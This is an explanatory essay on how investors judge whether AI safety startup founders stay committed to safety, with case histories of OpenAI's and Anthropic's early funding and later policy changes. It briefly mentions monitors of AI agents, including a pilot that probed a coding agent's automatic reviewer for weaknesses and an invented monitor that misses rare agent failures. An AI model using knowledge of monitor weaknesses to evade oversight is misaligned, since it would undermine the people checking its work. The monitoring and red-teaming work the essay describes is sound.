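# How investors screen AI safety startup founders for commitment to safety

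## What are investors trying to find out about a founder?

An AI safety startup is a young company that sells research or products meant to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. Many possible backers are ordinary venture investors, who buy part of a young company hoping to sell their stake later for far more. Others are mission-focused investors, who back a company partly for its expected effect on AI risk. These may be venture funds, wealthy individuals ("angel investors") or foundations.

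A mission-focused investor has to ask whether a company will succeed and whether its success would make AI safer, often when the company is just two people and a slide deck. Much of the answer depends on the founder, who will decide what the company builds as customers and new investors offer money for different things over the following years. Mission commitment is a founder's readiness to keep doing safety work when that means giving up money, growth or control. An investor cannot observe it directly, and a founder who is raising money has a strong incentive to claim it.

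### What safety startups sell

Most of the products help people find out what an AI system can do, or catch it doing something it shouldn't. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay written at the research organisation Apollo Research, names several sellers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Goodfire makes interpretability tools, which let engineers inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Gray Swan does red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to learn how it fails. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards and sells insurance.

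Irregular also sells red-teaming, along with security assessments, audits and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can or will do). Its customers are governments and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. This description comes from a conflict-of-interest statement in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with three Irregular employees among its authors. According to the statement, several of the agenda's recommendations could expand Irregular's market. That isn't improper, but it shows why investors may find it hard to distinguish a safety founder's honest view of what the world needs from a sales pitch, since both may contain the same recommendations.

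Apollo Research is an example of research turning into a business. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a product team, which is starting with tools that monitor AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* page describes one such tool, Watcher, for coding agents. The page also reports a September 2026 pilot in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex.

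In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes (2026) argue for doing safety work as a company partly because of the money available. They put venture capital in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as a leading AI safety grantmaker might give out in a year. They also argue that revenue is a reality check, since founders soon find out if nobody buys their product. Both have an interest here, as Mawby is building a safety company and Landes helped start a programme for founders at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Kat Woods on the other side. She argues that customers usually want their own lives to improve and don't care whether a purchase makes the world better. If Woods is right, a safety startup can learn quickly and accurately from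 its sales whether customers want its product, but not whether the product makes AI safer.

### From first cheque to exit

Startups often raise their first outside money, in a pre-seed round, before they have any revenue. Carta's *The State of Seed 2025* (2025) reports that 92% of pre-seed rounds now use SAFEs. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives the company money now in return for shares at a later funding round, so the first backer typically starts with no shares and no vote. A seed round follows, then Series A, Series B and so on. Each round should fund enough growth that the next investors will pay more per share. Investors make their return at the exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares go on sale to the public.

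When a larger company buys a startup, the buyer decides what the startup's tool is for, and the sale can come soon after a funding round. Promptfoo makes software for finding security weaknesses in AI systems. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) describes a $22 million round in 2025, backed by the venture firms Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, and a valuation of $119 million. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses.

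Founders' share of a company shrinks long before any exit, because each funding round creates new shares and leaves existing shareholders with a smaller fraction. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), the median founding team holds about 56% of the company at the seed round, 36% at Series A and 16.1% at Series C.

Control of the board also shifts, and the board hires and fires the chief executive and decides whether to sell the company. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced 7,780 venture-backed startups from 2002 to 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives controlled the board in 47% of companies. At the second, 36% of companies had shared control, in which neither side has a majority and independent directors break ties. By the fourth, investors controlled the board in 62%. Investors can often get a contractual veto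 over a sale, but they need board seats to start a sale or replace anyone.

Later investors may never have asked about the mission, even if they have nothing against it, and most of them manage other people's money and owe those people a return. New funding rounds also dilute the stake of the mission-focused investor who wrote the first cheque. That investor often has the most bargaining power at the beginning, when there is the least evidence about the founder.

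Founders now give up control more slowly than they used to, though. Ewens and Malenko found that the share of startups controlled by investors after the second financing fell from 60% for those first financed in 2003 to about 25% for those first financed in 2013. Carta finds that AI founders keep more ownership than other founders, 27.3% at Series B compared with 21.8%. The founder of a sought-after AI company may stay in charge for years, in which case the investor's early judgement of that person has to hold for just as long.

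### Safety work, capabilities work and safety-washing

Safety work is research or product development that aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. Capabilities work makes AI systems more able in general, whatever its effect on risk. One project can be both, which causes much of the difficulty in screening founders. Ren, Basart and colleagues point out in *Safetywashing* (2024) that a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. They propose reserving the term "AI safety" for research goals that are measurably distinct from general gains in capability.

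People working on AI safety and AI capabilities mix as much as their projects do. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared the AI field to a world where oil companies and Greenpeace are two wings of one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. So an investor can't infer much about a founder's commitment to safety from the people they associate with.

Safety-washing means presenting a company, product or result as doing more for safety than it does. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the Natural Resources Defense Council's *What Is Greenwashing?* traces to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld. He had noticed a hotel in Fiji asking guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which also saved the hotel money.

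*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the internet forum LessWrong, applied the idea of greenwashing to AI. It began with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every API (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to having read only the company's website and spoken to nobody there. Investors at a first meeting are not much better placed to judge a company. Scholl may have popularized the word "safetywashing" rather than coined it, since a commenter on the post remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

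*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a company can safety-wash by choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient, or by publicising a safety team but giving it little power. The post warns that people then work for or fund companies they would otherwise have avoided, and that a company which already gets credit for being safe has less reason to become so.

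One reader objected that the word "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against people with a different view of AI safety, because nobody knows the correct approach to it, whereas anyone can check an oil company's emissions. The reader's example was a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and works on harm from present-day systems. A founder with those views may be a bad fit for a fund that worries about extinction, but calling them a safety-washer would mistake disagreement for deception.

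Mission drift is a gradual move away from the founding purpose, often without any intent to deceive. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* reproduces a comment by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who fears that founders can easily rationalise each decision and end up on a path they cannot leave. Mawby and Landes are less worried, and call drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was ill-conceived. That is a fair defence of a founder who drops a useless safety product for a useful one, but it does not justify a slide into pure capabilities work, which they concede will happen at many safety startups.

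### Three ways to be wrong

An investor who backs a company to reduce AI risk may conclude some years later that it did not. The founder may never have been committed to safety, or may have been committed but changed under pressure, as critics say of OpenAI and Anthropic. Or the founder may have stayed committed, but the work did not reduce risk. Investors need a different check for each of these problems, as three invented cases show.

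*The founder was never committed to safety.* For example, a founder who has built a tool that helps AI agents finish more tasks might hear that safety funds are investing and rewrite the pitch around "trustworthy agents" without changing the product. An investor could catch this by looking into the founder's past. They can ask for last year's slide deck, find out what the founder worked on before safety funding was available, and call former colleagues.

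*The founder changed.* Another founder spent four years on interpretability research and sincerely believes the pitch. The company sells a tool for detecting deception in models. In its second year, a customer offers most of a year's revenue for a version that shows why a model fails at coding, so that the customer can train a better coder. The founder accepts to keep paying the safety researchers. Two years later, three of the company's forty employees are safety researchers. Reference calls before the investment would have found no problem, because the founder was sincere then. The investor could have asked at the start who would pay for what and which contracts the founder would refuse, but it is more useful to keep checking after investing.

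*The work did not reduce risk.* A third founder sells a monitor that halts AI agents when they misbehave, and turns down every lucrative opportunity that would divert the company from this work. The monitor works well on common errors. Banks that had held back from using agents now run thousands of them, and the agents fail in rarer ways that the monitor misses. Good evidence about the founder's character doesn't help investors spot this problem, and a stubborn founder may stay with the wrong plan for longer. Someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the company might catch the mistake by criticizing its theory of change, the stated steps by which its work is supposed to reduce risk.

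People who build monitors share this last worry. One commenter under *The case for AGI safety products*, who was thinking of building some, feared that they might turn out to be "things that make AI more reliable" for commerce, and suggested asking whether the capabilities team of a company indifferent to safety could have built the same thing. People disagree about how much a yes should count against a product. A critic of Mawby and Landes argued that AI's unreliability does much to slow its spread, so fixing it removes a protection. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, and that fewer obvious mistakes would change its course very little.

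### Why a founder's word settles so little

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her own ability. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, the employer can ask about her ability, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

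A founder who wants the cheque whether or not they are committed to safety is like the version of Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) states the general result that if a speaker always wants the listener to take the same action, the speaker's words carry no information in equilibrium.

Real conversations usually convey some information. Farrell and Rabin show that rough claims can be believable when the two sides' interests partly coincide, and they note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. A founder might want a mission-focused investor's money but not ten years of that investor's questions, so a "yes" is more informative when the investor has described those questions plainly.

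If investors cannot judge founders' commitment from what they say, though, they have to treat every founder as having average commitment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credits George Akerlof with showing that when sellers know more than buyers about quality, a market can shrink until mostly poor goods remain. Something similar could happen here if committed founders tire of suspicion and take ordinary venture money instead.

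The same prize went to Michael Spence, who showed when the better-informed side can prove itself through costly action. For an investor, a signal is anything observable that gives evidence about something unobservable, such as a founder's motives. A costly signal is one that is much harder for an uncommitted founder to give than for a committed one. According to a Harvard Business Review passage reprinted in NYU Stern's *Professor Michael Spence's research on signaling is featured*, the act has to be easy for people with the hidden quality and "difficult for anyone else".

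A sacrifice helps an investor identify committed founders only if it would cost uncommitted founders more. Suppose an investment is worth $500,000 to a founder, and the investor asks for an enforceable promise never to sell the company's tools for training more capable models. A committed founder might lose $50,000 of business by signing, and would still come out ahead. A founder who privately plans to make such sales might lose $2 million, and so would refuse. Leaving a well-paid job is also expensive, but it doesn't tell the two founders apart because both give up the same salary.

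CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds in a 2023 brief for policymakers. They carry over to founders fairly well:

- **Tying hands** is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a published list of things the company will not build.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the signaller accepts from the start. Years of safety research before anyone would fund it might count.
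- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with a yearly outside audit of how many staff do safety work.
- **Reducible costs** come up front but may be recovered, as when a company builds a more interpretable model that later wins customers.

Sunk costs are mostly evidence of what a founder wanted in the past, so they help investors screen out founders who were never committed to safety. Installment costs are more useful for catching founders whose commitment fades later, because the investor notices when the founder stops incurring them. None of the four shows whether the work reduces risk.

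The investor can also move first. Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 prize, studied how the less-informed side can draw out information by offering a choice. Insurers, for example, offer lower premiums to customers who accept a higher deductible, and people who expect few accidents tend to take the offer. A mission-focused investor might likewise let the founder choose between a high valuation on standard terms and a lower one with limits on what the company may sell. The test is imperfect, since a committed founder who is short of cash might also choose the higher valuation.

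## Did the safety-branded labs keep to what their early backers expected?

OpenAI and Anthropic both took early money from people who worried about AI risk, and both have since become enormous. Their backers left more evidence of what they expected than most investors do. Some of it was written at the time, in a grant write-up, funding announcements and company policies. The rest is what people remembered of private conversations and made public years later, when they already had opinions about how things had turned out. Much of the argument about OpenAI can be settled from documents, but the most bitter argument about Anthropic is over what its chief executive told an investor in private.

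### OpenAI's $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. He would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

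OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work its money would fund. It reasoned that a few organisations at the front of AI research would largely determine whether safety research became a respectable career, and would shape policy if very powerful AI arrived soon. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly among them. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

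In the write-up, Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely and expected more disagreements, but still judged the leadership "highly value-aligned". It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to inform Open Philanthropy about OpenAI's leaders therefore worked for them.

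Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its grant to OpenAI by asking whether OpenAI had become a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly moving it that way. Years later, Dustin Moskovitz gave a cautious answer to the second question in a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. He wrote that a single director's influence is hard to establish, but that Karnofsky had made room for discussion of safety concerns and pressed other leaders to spend time on them.

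Moskovitz was much more confident that the grant had done no harm. He gave an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without it. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its other funders would have given more. But OpenAI had already launched in 2015, and the harder question is whether the $30 million grant made it more likely to succeed.

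Another participant in the thread compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of an impressive model. If OpenAI could draw on the $1 billion its founders had announced, it was almost certain to win anyway, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant hardly mattered. But OpenAI said in 2024 that, as a nonprofit, it had raised under $45 million from Elon Musk and over $90 million from other donors. With about $135 million, the chance of drawing at least one winning ball is 74%, and without the grant it is 65%. The 1% is made up, so these figures only illustrate that the grant could have mattered. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, where some smaller milestones and an investor who liked the story were enough to raise the next round, without one big breakthrough.

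Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days and Toner lost her seat, even though OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the business. Critics of the grant take this as proof that the seat achieved very little. Its defenders reply that bettors on prediction markets gave Altman's removal a real chance of lasting, and that a reasonable bet can still lose. That is a fair defense of the 2017 decision, but the influence Open Philanthropy had paid for was gone by the time OpenAI faced its hardest commercial choices.

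### The fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem. Compute is computing power, the main expense in AI research.

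The pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023, though many people remembered it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, which is roughly how fast the largest training runs were growing, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be less than 0.1% of its total after four years.

Even this smaller amount may not have reached the team. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never met the commitment. Leike and Sutskever both resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

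OpenAI did not accept that it had broken the promise. In a letter to US senators that summer, it described the commitment as at least 20% of its computing resources over several years, and said this had always covered safety efforts across the whole company. The 2023 announcement had named one problem, aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could also include work such as filtering a chatbot's rude answers. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of compute by project, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept the promise under either description.

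Other staff had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance. He left in April 2024 and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. These departures are better evidence than outside complaints, because the people who left knew what happened inside the company and often gave up money to go. Their accounts still give only one side, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

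OpenAI also changed its stated mission, which earlier tax filings gave as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The new wording is close to a sentence in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, well before the trouble over safety staff, though critics focused on the missing word. The same edit removed a phrase about being unconstrained by the need to generate a financial return. An investor might learn more from that deletion, since it matches a change in how OpenAI raised money.

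### Who paid for Anthropic's first models

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, a 2023 interview with Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype, put more than $100 million into over a hundred startups, including DeepMind, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company.

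In May 2021 Anthropic announced a first round of $124 million led by Tallinn (Anthropic 2021). Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive), James McClave and a foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". At the time he was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but he also saw "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up everybody. He wanted someone he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

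Anthropic's second funding round, in 2022, shows how little control an early backer may have over who owns the company later. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor. FTX invested about $500 million for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy administrators sold most of the stake in 2024. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi state fund.

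### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, reports Moskovitz's impression that Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was the general impression of Anthropic around 2022, though the company never made a hard public commitment.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, reported a similar memory of a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or even beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. One of Anthropic's critics has since reported that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who invested in the second round, had the same impression. These are not three independent accounts, because Gwern already knew what Moskovitz had said when he gave his own,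 and Singh's is available only secondhand.

Anthropic's own statements at the time were less definite. In the 2021 funding announcement, Amodei said the goal was to make advances "that will let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy them. In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic wrote there that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, held it back from the public, and started releasing it once the gap with other public models had narrowed. Amodei said in an interview that labs shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than others, and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art".

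A commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the same essay, had recently heard much the same from an Anthropic employee, who said the company wanted to be near the front of the field so that its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead. A leaked 2023 pitch deck for investors, however, included the prediction that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

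In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models. People who thought there had been a promise now thought Anthropic had broken it. Others replied that test scores put Claude 3 roughly level with OpenAI's year-old GPT-4. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a discussion that spring, one critic called breaking a deployment commitment "really quite bad" but granted that the release might not have directly increased risk. Later Anthropic models clearly went past the frontier.

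Some Anthropic employees replied that staying behind the frontier had been a working priority for a few years but never an explicit commitment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, said that even before he joined, he had understood that the company would think carefully about each release, not that it had ruled out advancing the frontier.

Most of these accounts can be true together. A company may train the best model in the world and release it only after a competitor has released something similar. As Gwern pointed out, the pitch deck concerns training, while Moskovitz remembered something about launches. This doesn't fully clear Anthropic, because a major investor believed he had been told about a limit that the company did not think it had accepted. Others who supported Anthropic believed the same, and apparently nobody corrected them. The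 published evidence doesn't show whether Amodei changed his mind, expressed himself badly, or let a useful misunderstanding stand.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a written set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. If they were not ready, it would pause training more powerful models. Many people in AI safety considered this the most serious promise any frontier lab had made.

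On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will publish goals and grade its own progress towards them, but it says these are not "hard commitments". It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to Time magazine, Anthropic kept a much narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

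Anthropic gave three main reasons, though its announcement never mentions in plain words that the pause has gone:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger line. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
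- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued.

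The original policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic built filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse to comply with it, and switched on the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU have since written related requirements into law or official codes.

Critics answered that the pause would only ever matter when it hurt the company. Competitors were already racing in 2023, so competition was not new in 2026. Some asked what the policy had been for if the company could change it whenever compliance became too burdensome. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, thought the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic had also made smaller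 retreats. The policy's first version committed it to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment before version 3.0.

Anthropic's own account supports part of this criticism. The company writes that it met the earlier safeguards at reasonable cost, but that this might not remain true at higher levels. So it changed the promise before keeping it became expensive. But an investor who cares about risk should not want a lab to pause if the only effect is that a more careless lab takes the lead. The real disagreement is over whether a pause would have had that effect, and Anthropic's honesty doesn't settle it.

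### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founders were open about wanting to work with the largest models. They argue in *Core views on AI safety* that some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that stays far behind might spend years studying the wrong thing. Others add that if everyone worried about AI risk refuses to work on the most capable systems, the work will go ahead slightly slower, done entirely by people who aren't worried. They think having careful people involved is worth more than a small delay.

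The counter-argument is that a new competitor speeds up the others, though nobody can measure by how much. Tallinn held both views. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

Some of the staff who joined for safety reasons reject the charge of drift entirely. One, who joined in 2021, wrote that much of the criticism was factually wrong and that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he believed it. Before joining, he listed the events that would make him leave, and he added to the list as new issues arose. It includes a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy, and he resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay. Critics asked him whether version 3.0 counted as a violation, which is a fair question because a company can change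 its policy by the proper procedure without ever violating it. Still, writing down his conditions in advance gives others a way to check whether he keeps to them, and few founders or investors have done the same.

The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour is its dispute with the Pentagon. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as its own military contract. Anthropic kept its limits and went to court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes a split result. In August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional because it was retaliation for the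 company's speech. In September an appeals court in a separate case upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was the kind of test investors want to see, because giving way would have been easier and probably more profitable in the short run. Refusing pleased many employees and customers, but a company that cared only about revenue would still have found it hard to justify. The dispute reached its peak in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The same leaders kept one limit under heavy pressure and gave up another, so it makes little sense to score a company or a founder as simply committed or not. A long pause in training might have lost Anthropic its place in the industry, which is a bigger loss than the customers it gave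 up by refusing certain military uses.

None of this slowed the company's growth much. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise* (2026). It listed on the stock market on 19 November, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that it sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Members of the public can now own part of Anthropic without knowing its founding purpose, although a Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in choosing its directors.

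### Why Tallinn invested and Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, was also invited to invest in Anthropic's first round. He recalls a valuation of $1 billion. If that is right, the company was worth about 1,750 times as much after its first day of trading, and an early investor whose share had shrunk by 80% in later rounds would still have made about 350 times the original stake. Dai declined and says he doesn't regret it.

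Tallinn has explained in public comments why he invested in Anthropic. He thinks well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken ordinary venture capital from the start. He also thinks his giving, which rises and falls with his wealth, is most needed if AI progresses quickly. AI shares do well in that case, so the investment works as a kind of hedge, giving him more money for safety work when he would most want it.

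Dai refused because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought raised the risk of catastrophe. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. He had noticed, too, that investors like him would hold their shares through a vehicle whose manager did the voting. Anthropic told him that this is common among startups, and he thinks that is correct. But it meant that the company was not inviting safety-minded people in to oversee it, and Dai suspected that it mostly wanted their implicit endorsement.

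One reply to Dai was that he could have invested and stated his disagreements openly. Others answered that a shareholder who criticises a company may be shut out of its next funding round, and that anyone with a fortune in its shares will be slow to support a law that would halve their price. Tallinn is a partial counterexample. He told Semafor that he doubted whether Anthropic should be doing its work at all while he was one of its best-known backers, though few investors are wealthy enough to be so relaxed about the financial risk.

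Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic could have got from other investors. Tallinn is probably right that it could have raised the money elsewhere. Endorsement is harder to replace, because money from a venture fund does not reassure a worried researcher that a lab is safe to join. Tallinn concedes that "aligned" investors may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. Some of his critics think early staff came largely because safety people seemed to approve, and that this accounts for much of what the company became. Asking Anthropic's first fifty employees why they joined would help test this, but nobody seems to have published their answers.

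Dai is also sceptical about the proceeds. He finds it hard to identify people he can trust to spend money on AI risk without making things worse, and has often regretted trying. If his doubt is justified, Tallinn's plan is much less promising, since a large return only helps if it pays for good safety work. Tallinn agrees that funders constantly struggle to tell whether a project helps or harms, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

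His first reason works less well for small companies. An unknown founder may have no other source of funding, so the company's existence can depend on a mission-focused investor's money. That makes a good investment more valuable, but it also means the investor can't excuse a bad one by saying somebody else would have funded the company.

### What a careful investor could have known

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's own page showed that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI in general, that the grant was for general support and not tied to safety research, and that Open Philanthropy would have one seat on a board it did not control. Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million was so small beside OpenAI's announced $1 billion that OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal, namely the endorsement of a respected safety funder.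 Four years later, Dai suspected Anthropic of the same motive. Anyone could have asked in 2017 what a single director would be able to do if the chief executive disagreed, even though nobody could have known that the board would fire Altman and fail to keep him out.

The 2021 funding announcement listed the founding team's past work, including GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. The team had made AI more capable by making it larger, and was now raising money for "computationally-intensive research". Each larger model would need a larger round of funding, from investors less patient with a lab that chose to come second. Dai had formed his view of Amodei's approach to safety from a private essay Amodei wrote on the power of scale, which investors could have asked to read.

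Outsiders could also see the weak points of the 2023 scaling policy without special access. The company had written it, could amend it, and had left the most demanding safety levels largely undefined. Outsiders had more trouble predicting how much pressure would follow. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after Gwern's conversation with Amodei, and set off a commercial race that moved much faster than most people had planned for. A founder who was sincere in October could have been working in a different industry by spring.

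The misunderstanding over the frontier was easier to avoid. An investor who thinks a founder has promised to release only second-best models can send an email the same evening describing the promise as they understood it. They can also ask whether the limit applies to training or only to releases, what would count as a meaningful advance, and whether the founder will tell investors before changing the policy. Anthropic's answer would not have been legally binding, but Moskovitz would have known in 2022 whether the company thought it had made him a promise.

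## How often do smaller safety startups move away from safety work?

People usually cite OpenAI and Anthropic first, but a mission-focused investor more often meets companies of five or fifty people. People disagree about what usually happens to these smaller companies. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay by Mawby and Landes, recommends doing safety work as a business. A critic replied under the essay that AI safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The critic didn't rule out a good one, but wanted any new company to explain why its plan would work when earlier ones had failed.

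The authors replied that they knew of too few safety startups that had moved away from safety work to call it a pattern. They accepted Anthropic as the strongest example, but noted that it had also argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They added that nonprofits go wrong too, since grantmakers can keep funding a researcher who spends years on the wrong problem. By some estimates, capabilities work gets roughly 250 times as much money as safety work, so they would rather look for bets that might do a great deal of good than avoid every bet that might do harm.

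Neither side counted how many startups have moved away from safety work. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because the essay concedes that many startups with a strong safety thesis will drift into capabilities work. The critic claimed both that these companies change and that the change does harm, so the cases need checking on both points.

### Goodfire and the turn to training

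Goodfire described its mission as advancing "humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" when it announced a $7 million seed round in 2024. Eric Ho, the chief executive, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, had come from a recruiting software company. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors.

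In a December 2024 statement on safety, Goodfire, already a public benefit corporation, called auditing and red-teaming one of the most promising uses of its technology. It had also removed harmful features from its first product, Ember, before releasing it. The company then presented interpretability mostly as a way to inspect and steer finished models.

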